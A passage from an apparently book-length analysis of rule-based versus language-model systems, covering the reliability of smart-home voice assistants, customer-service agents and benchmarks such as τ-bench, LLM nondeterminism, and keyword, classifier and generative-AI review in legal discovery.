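The model is good at setting up routines but bad at running them. Wroclawski asked Alexa+ to turn on his garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and it created a routine that runs between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The model chose those hours itself, but it did so only once, and he could read the result in the app and change it. After that, a sensor triggers a fixed series of actions. Tuohy's coffee routine, by contrast, depended on a spoken request, so the assistant had to interpret her words anew every morning. She found that setting up routines by voice had become much easier, but running them had become less reliable. When the trigger is a clock or a sensor rather than a spoken request, it is probably safer to have a model write the rule and ordinary software execute it.

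### Anecdotes and failure rates

None of these reviewers counted attempts, so their accounts show that certain failures occur but not how often. Anish Kattukaran, who heads product development for Google Home, sets a standard for simple commands in Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over*, saying they have to "work 10 out of 10 times".

Ten successes in ten trials are weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. Suppose a household gives twenty commands a day. An assistant that gets 99% of them right will fail about six times a month, and one that gets 99.9% right will fail about once in seven weeks. The household would notice the difference, but ten trials are too few to reveal it. Even an assistant that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing all ten. If an assistant fails 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least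 one failure.

Research by Dhruv Jain, who directs a laboratory at the University of Michigan, comes closer to a controlled comparison. He told Tuohy that it had also found the newer assistants less reliable than the older ones, although people like talking to them. The article gives no figures from that research, so it is evidence that reliability fell, but not of how much. Jain describes the choice as between a "100 percent accurate non-probabilistic model" and a less accurate one that can do more. That description is too generous to the old assistants, which also relied on trained models. In Wroclawski's house, they had become buggy enough that he started moving his devices to other systems.

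The companies publish figures on use instead. Digital Trends reports Amazon's claim that customers who upgrade increase their smart-home engagement by nearly 50% in the first month. In Observer's *Andy Jassy Needs Alexa to Close the Sale* (2026), Amazon's chief executive says that interactions with Alexa rose more than fivefold in a year. People clearly use the product more, and they probably wouldn't if it failed constantly. But the number of interactions is a flawed measure of reliability, because someone who has to ask three times for the lights may add three to the total.

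Some failures also have nothing to do with language models. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some routines linked to alarms in Google's clock app didn't run after the alarm, and tapping them opened the wrong settings page. That looks like an ordinary programming fault, the kind any large migration produces. Voice control had also stopped working for some lights with non-English names, according to the same report, which could have been caused by either the language model or the ordinary code. Forum users see only that the lamp stayed off, so their complaints mix the two kinds of fault.

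In ordinary household use, nobody optimises against these assistants. Users gain nothing when a request is misinterpreted, so the failures reflect lost consistency, not exploitation. People do adapt their wording to the software, but they do it to be understood. The old assistants responded to a phrase the same way each time, so users could learn which phrases worked and drop the rest. This made those assistants look better than they would have in a test on freely worded requests. Such learning is less useful with a model whose response to the same sentence can change. The new assistants may therefore understand more of the ways to ask for light, yet fail more often on the sentence a family has used for eight years.

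### Patterns first, model second

Home Assistant, a free, open-source program for controlling devices from different manufacturers, uses both fixed rules and a language model, and tries the rules first. Its own assistant, Assist, compares each request with fixed sentence patterns. A simplified pattern might be "turn on the [room] light", where [room] can be any room in the house. If the request fits a pattern, Assist runs the corresponding command. Otherwise, the request goes to a language model, if the user has set one up. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives "Turn on the kitchen light" as a request for the patterns and "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" as one for the model. Some programs that check mathematical answers also try a rule before a model.

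The developers' stated reasons are speed and lower energy use, but the arrangement also makes the system more consistent. In the earlier example of a household with twenty commands a day, suppose sixteen fit a pattern and the patterns never fail. If the model gets 98% of requests right, sending it everything produces about twelve failures a month, while sending it only the other four commands a day produces between two and three. The real reduction is likely to be smaller, because requests that fit no pattern tend to be difficult ones, on which the model does worse than its average.

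This order also has drawbacks. People still have to write and maintain patterns in every language, which is work the model was supposed to save. The model doesn't process requests that match a pattern, so it can't correct the error when a loosely written pattern accepts a sentence it shouldn't. A small change in wording can also move a request from the fast, predictable pattern matcher to the slower model without the user knowing why the response changed.

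Splitting the work between Assist and a language model can also separate a request from its context. If Assist handles "Add milk to my shopping list" and the user then says just "Add rice", the second request fits no pattern, and a model that had not received the first would lack the information needed to add rice to the same list. Home Assistant's developers solved this by passing the latest commands from Assist to the model.

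They also reduced the wait for spoken replies by starting the speech as soon as the first words were ready. In a test with a small model on a home computer, this cut the delay before a long story began to play from 5.31 seconds to 0.56 with a local speech program, and from 6.62 to 0.51 with their cloud service. Starting early helps with stories and answers, but probably does little for a command to turn on a lamp, because the lamp can't come on until the model has finished writing the call.

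For users who want a model, the post recommends a leaderboard compiled by Allen Porter, a contributor who tests models on household tasks. In September 2025 the newest cloud models ranked close together, and recent models that run at home on a graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory performed nearly as well. The post describes only the ranking, which helps users choose a model but not decide whether to let one control the lights. Users who don't want a model can leave the feature off.

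### Repairs at Google and Amazon

Google divides the work between two models. A more constrained version of Gemini responds to "Hey Google" and handles lights, timers and music, while the freer Gemini Live takes over when the user asks for a chat. Kattukaran told Tuohy that Google eventually wants Gemini Live to run everything. Amazon also uses several models for different purposes. Riedl doubts that using several models solves the problem, because in his view nobody has worked out how to train a language model to be precise when it should be and improvise when it can. Greatly reducing the randomness would make the assistant more predictable, he says, but it is also supposed to invent bedtime stories.

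Google has been fixing individual faults several times a month, and some of the fixes bring back features of the older design. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) describes an August change to broadcasts, which are spoken messages that play on the other speakers in the house. Users can now ask for a broadcast first and dictate the message after the assistant responds, which Google expects to reduce misunderstandings. A program with intents and slots asks for a missing slot in the same way.

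A November update made a similar change for ambiguous rooms. According to ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer*, a request for the bedroom lights in a house with several bedrooms could previously switch on the wrong ones or be refused. Gemini should now ask which bedroom the speaker means, which causes a harmless delay of a few seconds instead of a wrong action. Google gave no figures for the improvement in accuracy.

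Google now lets outside AI programs create and change automations in Google Home, but fixed restrictions still block sensitive security actions. These restrictions are close to the "policy layer" that Zinkevich recommended.

Google's home assistant was improving by late November 2026. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that faster handling of common commands had reached all users in the early-access programme. Google had also fixed two faults. Gemini sometimes lost track of the context when someone turned the living-room lights off and soon afterwards asked for them back on, and it wrongly replied that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music. Google was still fixing problems with such basic requests a year after launch, though some users had begun to warm to the product.

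Alexa+ has improved too, at least in one home. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises an unnamed reviewer's year with it, in which the wait for a timer or a general answer fell from 10–15 seconds to 3–5. Control of the home clearly improved, although this took her months of deleting old routines and duplicate devices. A Bosch coffee machine still didn't reliably make coffee, which suggests the reviewer may be Tuohy again. If so, the two accounts describe one household at two dates and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

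Amazon completed its American rollout of Alexa+ in February 2026. Every Prime membership now includes it, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). The German columnist could still switch back to the old Alexa in November. According to Android Planet's *De Google Assistent verdwijnt nu echt van je Google-speaker*, Google will retire Assistant on its speakers on 2 August 2027, after which owners will no longer be able to switch back and will need Gemini even to set a kitchen timer.

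## Customer-service procedures written as instructions to a model

A voice command usually asks for one action, but a customer-service request often takes several, in a sequence the company sets. For example, before a shop takes back a kettle, someone has to find the purchase, check the date and offer a refund or a replacement, and the company may want to send a satisfaction survey at the end. The target is to give the customer the outcome they are entitled to by following the company's procedure.

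Older chatbots stored the procedure as a decision tree. Each point in the tree held a question and a list of possible next points, and the program chose the next one by keyword or with an intent classifier. A message containing "return" led to a request for the order number, which led to a date check. A customer who answered "it was a present, I don't have the number" often got the same question again, because nobody had written a branch for presents. But the program always kept track of its place in the tree, so if the designers put a survey at the end of every path, every customer who finished a path received it.

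The newer design gives the whole procedure as written instructions to an agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next. The agent also receives the conversation and a list of actions it can call, such as looking up an order. The model can deal with the present, but the survey is now just a sentence in the prompt, and the model may fail to act on it.

### Agentforce and the missing surveys

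Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has a platform for such agents called Agentforce. It announced in *Agentforce Brings Vivint Customer Service Teams 24/7 Support* (2024) that Vivint, an American home-security company with over two million customers, was using the platform for routine requests such as troubleshooting devices. From the start, a fixed rule required the agent to pass a case to a human if it couldn't solve the problem within a set number of steps.

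In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to a summary by the investment platform Longport, Vivint had instructed Agentforce to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but sometimes no survey went out. Vivint and Salesforce then added "deterministic triggers" to send it every time. Agentforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, also said, according to the summary, that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight.

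The original article about this episode is behind a paywall, and summaries of it differ in what they include. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* doesn't mention Vivint. Longport gives no figure for the missing surveys and no cause. The model may have overlooked the instruction, the conversation may have ended in a way the instruction didn't cover, or there may have been an ordinary bug.

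Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce considers it an oversimplification to say it has lost confidence in language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that the aim was greater control over how agents operate. But Thattai seems to accept that reliability is a problem, since he also said that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay".

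### Errors over several steps

Salesforce describes the weaknesses of the earlier Agentforce in a guide for software architects. The model made every decision afresh from the customer's latest message, and nothing outside the model reliably stored the results of earlier steps. If the conversation went off topic, the agent could lose details it had already collected, and the customer had to start again. The agent also had no record of completed steps, so it sometimes returned to a finished step and got stuck in a loop. A procedure that passed its tests could take a different route in live use, and engineers could not reliably reproduce that route to find the fault.

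Even a small error rate matters when a procedure is long. If an agent gets each of eight steps right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes all eight correctly in about 66% of conversations (0.95⁸). At 90% per step, the figure is 43%. To get the whole procedure right 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.4% on each step.

Real failures are rarely independent. If they cluster in the same difficult conversations, more conversations finish without an error, and 66% is too low. At the extreme, if every failure falls in the same 5% of conversations, the agent completes the other 95% correctly. Still, the calculation shows why companies move steps from the model into code. If five of the eight steps run as code that never fails, the model gets all three remaining steps right about 86% of the time.

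### The same request, different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually samples one, meaning it draws at random according to those probabilities. If "refund" has a probability of 70% and "replacement" 30%, identical messages will lead to a replacement about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

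Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

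Rounding and batching together cause this. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

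The same request can get different answers because it is processed in a batch with other people's requests, and a customer can't control how many other people are using the service. Engineers often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't cause the variation in ordinary text generation, since the same batch gives the same results each time.

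The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the new calculations increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% with other software.

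Producing the same output for the same input makes faults easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the agent correct. A deterministic model that skips the survey after a certain conversation will skip it every time that conversation occurs. The next customer will also word the complaint differently, which makes it a new input that the model may handle differently.

### Succeeding in every trial

A company therefore needs to know how often an agent succeeds and whether it keeps succeeding at the same task. At Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed *τ-bench* to test this. A language model plays the customer, following a brief that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it handles 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

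The grading uses fixed rules. The final database must match the one correct outcome exactly, and for some tasks the agent's replies must contain certain strings, such as "54.04" for a sum of money. The agent and the customer can otherwise word the conversation however they like. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these rules allow false positives. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

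Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of k repeated trials of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With eight successes in ten trials, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits programmers, who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer normally gets only one attempt.

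In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single trial. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of completing the same task in all eight trials, was below 25%. If every trial had independently had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The real figure was higher because the agent succeeded reliably on some tasks and almost always failed on others. The simulated customer ran at temperature one, so its wording changed from trial to trial. The agent ran at temperature zero, so its own sampling can't explain the inconsistency.

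Yao and colleagues also deleted the written policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had mostly succeeded through common sense rather than by following the instructions. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are more arbitrary, its score fell by 22.4 points, to 10.8%. In one retail failure, the agent exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange a second. The policy allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent should have found out every item the customer wanted to exchange before starting.

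These scores are now out of date, and the benchmark has become harder. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench, which adds telecom support tasks in which the agent has to ask the customer to carry out some of the steps. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* adds banking tasks in which the agent must first find the relevant procedure in a large collection of documents. The best single-trial score on these tasks rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, according to Barres (2026), who works on the benchmarks. Newer models have probably raised it further.

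Average scores can also hide differences in consistency, so a company that chooses by them may pick the less consistent model. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* covers a different set of agent tasks. In the organisers' own test runs, GPT-5.2 averaged 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67%, but GPT-5.2 succeeded in all three trials on only 53% of tasks, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Code for the steps that must happen

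Salesforce released a redesigned Agentforce in February 2026. Developers now describe an agent in a language called Agent Script, which separates logic from prompts. The logic, made up of conditions and sequences of actions, runs as ordinary code. The prompts go to the model, which interprets the customer's messages and writes replies. Salesforce advises developers to write anything they can as code and use the model only for the rest.

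Its main example is a bank transfer. The agent collects the two account numbers and the amount, and the program stores them as variables so they aren't lost if the conversation digresses. Code then checks that nothing is missing, that the amount is within the limit and that the account holds enough money. If there isn't enough, the code calculates the shortfall and the model explains it to the customer. A variable called validation_passed starts as false and becomes true only after all the checks succeed. Until then, the list of actions the model can call doesn't include the transfer.

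This matters more here than it did for lamps and timers, because some customers gain from an agent's mistakes and will keep rephrasing a request until it works. They can't talk the model into calling an action that isn't on its list, but this protection covers only coded conditions. If the model has to judge whether a customer's story deserves a goodwill refund, a persuasive lie may still succeed. τ-bench provides little evidence about this, since its simulated customers follow a brief and aren't trying to cheat.

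The code can be wrong too. One block of Agent Script runs before the model and again after every action and every new message. If a developer put Vivint's survey there, the script would send it several times in one conversation, unless a variable recorded that it had already been sent. Another block runs after the model, but the program skips it whenever an action displays its result directly to the customer, so a survey placed there would not be sent in those conversations. Loops are also still possible, because an action stays available after it has run unless the developer blocks it. As with Kestrel's rules, though, an engineer can trace each of these faults to a line of the script.

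Salesforce's guide doesn't give failure rates for the old and new versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Salesforce also warns that hard-coding too much makes an agent rigid and expensive to maintain, which are much the same problems the old decision tree had.

### Which differences matter

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that engineers should worry only about variation that affects what happens next. They define a function π that keeps the relevant properties of a result and discards the rest. Two results y and y′ are equivalent for the process if π(y) = π(y′). For a refund, π might keep the amount, the account and whether the survey went out, and ignore the wording of the apology, so two conversations that differ in almost every sentence can still produce equivalent results. The model can vary freely until its result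 reaches an exit check, a set of conditions that the engineers fix in advance, and only a result that passes takes effect.

It is hard to choose which properties to check. In the paper's own example, an agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. Two runs produce different code that passes all the tests, and the exit check accepts both. But nobody specified whether account numbers in lower-case letters are valid, so one version might accept a number that the other rejects. τ-bench has the same gap when it passes an agent that never asked the customer to confirm.

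Mandl and colleagues also recommend placing the check before any step that can't be undone. A late survey does little harm, while money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. They ran no experiments of their own, but they cite Dhage's measurements of repeated agent runs in regulated tasks. Restricting the agent to fixed states, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects on consistency. In most configurations, the remaining variation disappeared only when the program also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before letting it call any tools.

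## Finding relevant documents in lawsuits

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents, in a stage called discovery. For example, investors suing an energy company might ask for everything about the shredding of records, and the company then has to search perhaps millions of e-mails, reports and minutes. Under federal rules, its lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and an incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer. But the court must limit any search whose burden outweighs its likely benefit.

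The goal is to predict whether a senior lawyer who knows the case would judge that a document falls within the request. Often less than 2% of a collection does, so a program that rejected every document would be over 98% accurate. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a program finds, therefore matters much more than accuracy.

### Keyword search on a real case

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured the recall of keyword search. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) collected for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. STAIRS could search for words anywhere in a document, in the same sentence or next to each other, and could combine these conditions.

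Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into searches and sent the results to the lawyers, who graded each document and asked for more searches if needed. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had met that standard.

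To find relevant documents the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection where they expected to find the most. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that they weren't search results. Over the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The recall figure is an upper limit, since the samples covered only part of the remaining collection. The experiment took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why few people have repeated it.

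The lawyers were astonished, but their confidence is easy to understand. About four in five of the documents they received were relevant, and they never saw the documents the search had missed. Similarly, the online shop's staff notice when a refund form is sent in error but not when a claim is missed.

Most of the relevant documents that were missed were missed because of their wording. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics of what had happened used that word, but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here". Documents about "steel quantity" sometimes gave only the number of girders and beams, and some writers spelled "gauge" as "guage". Another request started with three key terms, and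 Blair and Maron later found relevant documents using 26 more. They traced one device, "trap correction", through four other names, including "Roman circle method" and "air truck", and stopped after more than 40 hours only because they had run out of time.

A broad search for a single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so searchers also required a second word, but each added word excluded some relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's illustration, a searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. The figures for the second word are 0.5 and 0.6. If these four events are independent, the search finds a given relevant document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%.

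### Learning from labelled examples

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, replaces the list of search words with a trained classifier. Lawyers first find some relevant documents, usually with an ordinary search, and label what they read as relevant or not. The classifier learns which words distinguish the two groups and scores every unread document. The lawyers read and label the highest-scoring documents, then the program retrains on the larger set and ranks the rest again. They repeat this until they meet a stopping rule, for example that new relevant documents have become so rare that finding another costs more than it is worth.

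With a classifier, nobody has to think of every wording in advance. If a lawyer marks a document containing both "trap correction" and "wire warp" as relevant, the classifier can raise the score of documents that contain only "wire warp". A relevant document that shares no vocabulary with any labelled document will still rank low.

The study that did most to promote TAR was *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), by the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack. It used results from TREC, an annual evaluation of search methods run by an American government institute. Participants searched 836,165 e-mails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents that matched invented requests. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo had handled four requests, and H5, a San Francisco company, had handled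 one. For comparison, law students or professional reviewers had judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack used these judgments to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
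| An accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall isn't statistically significant. Manual precision could fall to 5% because relevant documents were so rare. The figures imply that about 0.3% of the collection concerned prepay transactions, so reviewers who wrongly accepted about 4% of everything else would end up with mostly irrelevant documents.

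Many of the errors in manual review were clear-cut. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected for two of the requests. They judged 65% to be relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% to be debatable. In one of the clearly relevant documents, the sender wrote that he would be shredding until 11 a.m.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because these seemed most likely to beat manual review, so the result shows that TAR can do better, not that it usually does. One of the two teams was Cormack's own. The answer key used the manual reviewers' labels except where a team appealed and a senior lawyer agreed. The teams had also been able to consult that lawyer about what counted as relevant. Grossman and Cormack reply that the manual reviewers had more detailed written guidance, and that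 errors nobody appealed made the manual reviews look better than they were. Durusau (2011), in *The Information Explosion and a Great Article by Grossman and Cormack*, objected that TAR was still human review, with technology to help. The objection is fair, at least for Waterloo, where a person read every document the team handed over.

H5 relied on deterministic searches, so its success doesn't fit a simple story of models replacing rules. It wrote many very narrow searches, each catching only a few documents, and corrected them by reading samples totaling 20,000 documents. It reached 76% recall on the request about destroying documents. Salton (1986) had argued that Blair and Maron's searchers could have found more by broadening their queries or using the program's ranking, with some loss of precision. One request is little evidence, but H5's result supports him insofar as it shows that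 keyword rules can exceed 20% recall. H5 probably did better because it kept finding wordings it had missed as it read the samples.

### Sampling the rejected documents

In a hypothetical case, a program accepts 10,000 documents and rejects 90,000. Lawyers read the accepted ones and find that 8,100 are relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones. That is 1% of the sample, so the program has probably missed about 900 relevant documents, and recall is about 8,100 / (8,100 + 900), or 90%.

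Fifteen documents give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 500 to 1,480 missed documents, which puts recall between 85% and 94%. To halve the width of that range, the lawyers would have to read about four times as many rejected documents, or 6,000.

The 1% is also easy to misread. If the program had found 900 relevant documents instead of 8,100, the same sample would mean that it had missed half of the total. Careless checking of the sample can also make a search look better than it is. If the reader overlooks five of the fifteen relevant documents in the sample, the estimated number of missed documents falls to 600 and estimated recall rises to 93%.

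### Language models as reviewers

A large language model needs no labelled examples to start. Before a manual review, senior lawyers write a protocol that explains what counts as relevant, which can run from a few pages to dozens. *Beyond the Bar*, a preprint on the website of the software company Relativity, describes using such a protocol as the prompt for GPT-4 in a live case.

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published the most discussed test so far, which compared two Relativity products on 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. One, aiR, uses a language model. The other, an active-learning classifier, worked with a team of 24 reviewers. A document was relevant only if it showed that certain drug regulations were followed, violated or recklessly disregarded. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

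Measured against the expert, aiR had a recall of 88% and a precision of 29%, while the classifier and reviewers together had a recall of 64% and a precision of 39%. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% intervals for recall are wide (78–94% and 52–75%), but they don't overlap. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that aiR took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the other review took 1,123 hours.

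Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and dispute that aiR did better. They point out that aiR's verdicts were final, whereas the reviewers could reject anything the classifier put forward. If the same reviewers also make the final decision on aiR's documents, its recall falls to 59.5%, slightly below the classifier's 64%. If nobody filters either system's documents, recall is 88% for aiR and 97% for the classifier. The second comparison overstates the classifier's performance, though, because the classifier had put forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection.

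Cormack and Grossman's better evidence comes from another classifier, S-CAL, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. It roughly matched aiR's results and ran in seconds on ordinary hardware. S-CAL is their own method, so they aren't neutral. S-CAL also still needs the labels, and labeling 2,000 documents at the Redgrave team's pace would take about 50 to 65 hours. On this evidence, the language model saves lawyers' time but doesn't find more relevant documents than a well-trained older classifier.

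The expert also changed some of his judgements after Keeling's team showed him the model's reasoning on 151 close calls that he had marked as not relevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If he was right the second time, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that no second expert checked the documents, so the study can't show whether the model's reasoning corrected his mistakes or merely persuaded him. Nor did anyone test whether it could lead him to reject documents he had marked as relevant.

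The review team followed the standard practice of sampling the documents it had set aside. This check gave a recall of 100%, but recall for the whole process was 64%. The classifier had put forward nearly all the relevant documents, and the reviewers then rejected about a third of them. According to Cameron, the standard check couldn't detect those mistakes. The sample has to be drawn from all the documents that didn't reach the other side, whether a program or a person rejected them.

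### The wording of the prompt

Lawyers can use a classifier's scores to set a threshold anywhere along the ranking. Cormack and Grossman found only two usable settings for aiR, including or excluding the documents it had marked as marginal, and no principled way to choose between them. The prompt can also shift the threshold, often unintentionally.

In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) gave the same guidelines to 15 people who had published research on search and to 15 language models, and asked them to write prompts for judging whether a passage answers a web query. The researchers compared the judgments with official human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For yes-or-no judgments by GPT-4o, the usable prompts written by people averaged 0.27 (standard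 deviation about 0.31), while those written by models averaged 0.43 (standard deviation about 0.05). So a competent person's prompt could work well or very badly, and its author couldn't have known which without testing it against the labelled examples that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Newer models seem steadier. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested eight of them with identical relevance criteria, varying only the politeness of the surrounding text. Most hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, became stricter when the prompt was either rude or very deferential. This raised its agreement with the human labels, but apparently only because it had been too lenient before. With more lenient human labels, the same change would have lowered its agreement. One deferential wording also cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, while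 two others, equally polite, caused no such drop.

Both studies used short web passages, so the effect on legal documents may be larger or smaller. Redgrave's data can't show which, because the firm tried only one set of prompts and keeps those prompts confidential.

### From Da Silva Moore to Schulte

Courts accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) fairly early. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving it. Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* quotes his view that TAR "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases" where it may save significant legal fees. He addressed TAR again in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015).

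Research helped, though judges sometimes overstated its findings. Grossman and Cormack list a 2014 order from a federal court in Nevada that cites their study for the claim that TAR is "far more accurate" than human review or keyword searches. But the study found no significant gain in recall over human review. It didn't test ordinary keyword searching on the Enron documents, and one of its two successful teams used searches.

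At the end of 2025, no court had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. According to Peck (2026), the first federal decision to accept this was *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which a magistrate judge in California signed on 30 June 2026. LinkedIn planned to filter its documents by keyword and then have aiR, a generative AI tool, judge the relevance of those that remained. Baker McKenzie's *Early court approval for AI document review* (2026) reports that the court found both steps reasonable and proportionate, and declined to make LinkedIn disclose more about the tool unless the plaintiffs identified a specific deficiency in what it handed over.

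The order is narrower than some headlines implied. Peck notes that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned the use of AI for the final decision. The order settles one dispute on one set of facts, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* explains that it doesn't bind other courts.

The keyword filter deserves more attention than the model. A memo that refers to the accident only as an "unfortunate situation" never reaches the model if the filter requires the word "accident". Suppose the filter lets through 60% of the relevant documents and the model accepts 88% of those. Overall recall is then 53%, and a sample of the model's rejects would include none of the 40% that the filter removed.

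Plaintiffs also have difficulty meeting the requirement to identify a specific deficiency. The requirement protects the producing party from speculative complaints, but plaintiffs see only the documents they receive. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had the same limited view, and they were satisfied when they had found only 20% of the relevant documents.

### A party that may prefer to find less

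People wrote most of these documents before anyone planned the search, so they had no reason to optimise their wording to fool a classifier. The euphemisms in Blair and Maron's collection were presumably meant to soften blame, and accidentally caused keyword searches to miss relevant documents.

The party that runs the search pays for it and may lose the case because of what it finds. That party usually chooses the keywords, the prompt, the threshold and when to stop, and it can use any of these to reduce recall without altering any documents. Even an honest party can overestimate how well its prompt works. If it tries several prompts and keeps the one with the fewest misses in a sample, it is selecting partly for luck, which is regressional Goodhart. It needs a fresh sample to find out how good the prompt is.

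A party may also want to hand over too many documents, to hide a damaging memo among irrelevant ones. At aiR's precision of 29%, about seven in ten of the documents handed over would be irrelevant. But handing over too much risks giving away the party's confidential exchanges with its own lawyers.

The published figures don't show how well a party would search if it were reluctant to hand over documents. The teams at TREC were competing for the best balance of recall and precision, and the Redgrave reviewers had no stake in the opioid cases. In a better test of a real search, an independent person would draw a random sample from the whole collection, before any keyword filter, and mix in some documents the search had accepted, so that whoever reviews them doesn't know which is which. American prosecutors already apply some pressure for outside scrutiny. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026)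 report in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* that prosecutors often demand details of a company's review protocol and ask probing questions about its AI methods.

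## Detecting abusive language

Websites with comment sections receive far more messages than their staff can read, so they use programs to flag abusive posts. Companies that train language models on web pages also use programs to flag the worst pages and leave them out. A false positive is a harmless text that the program flags.

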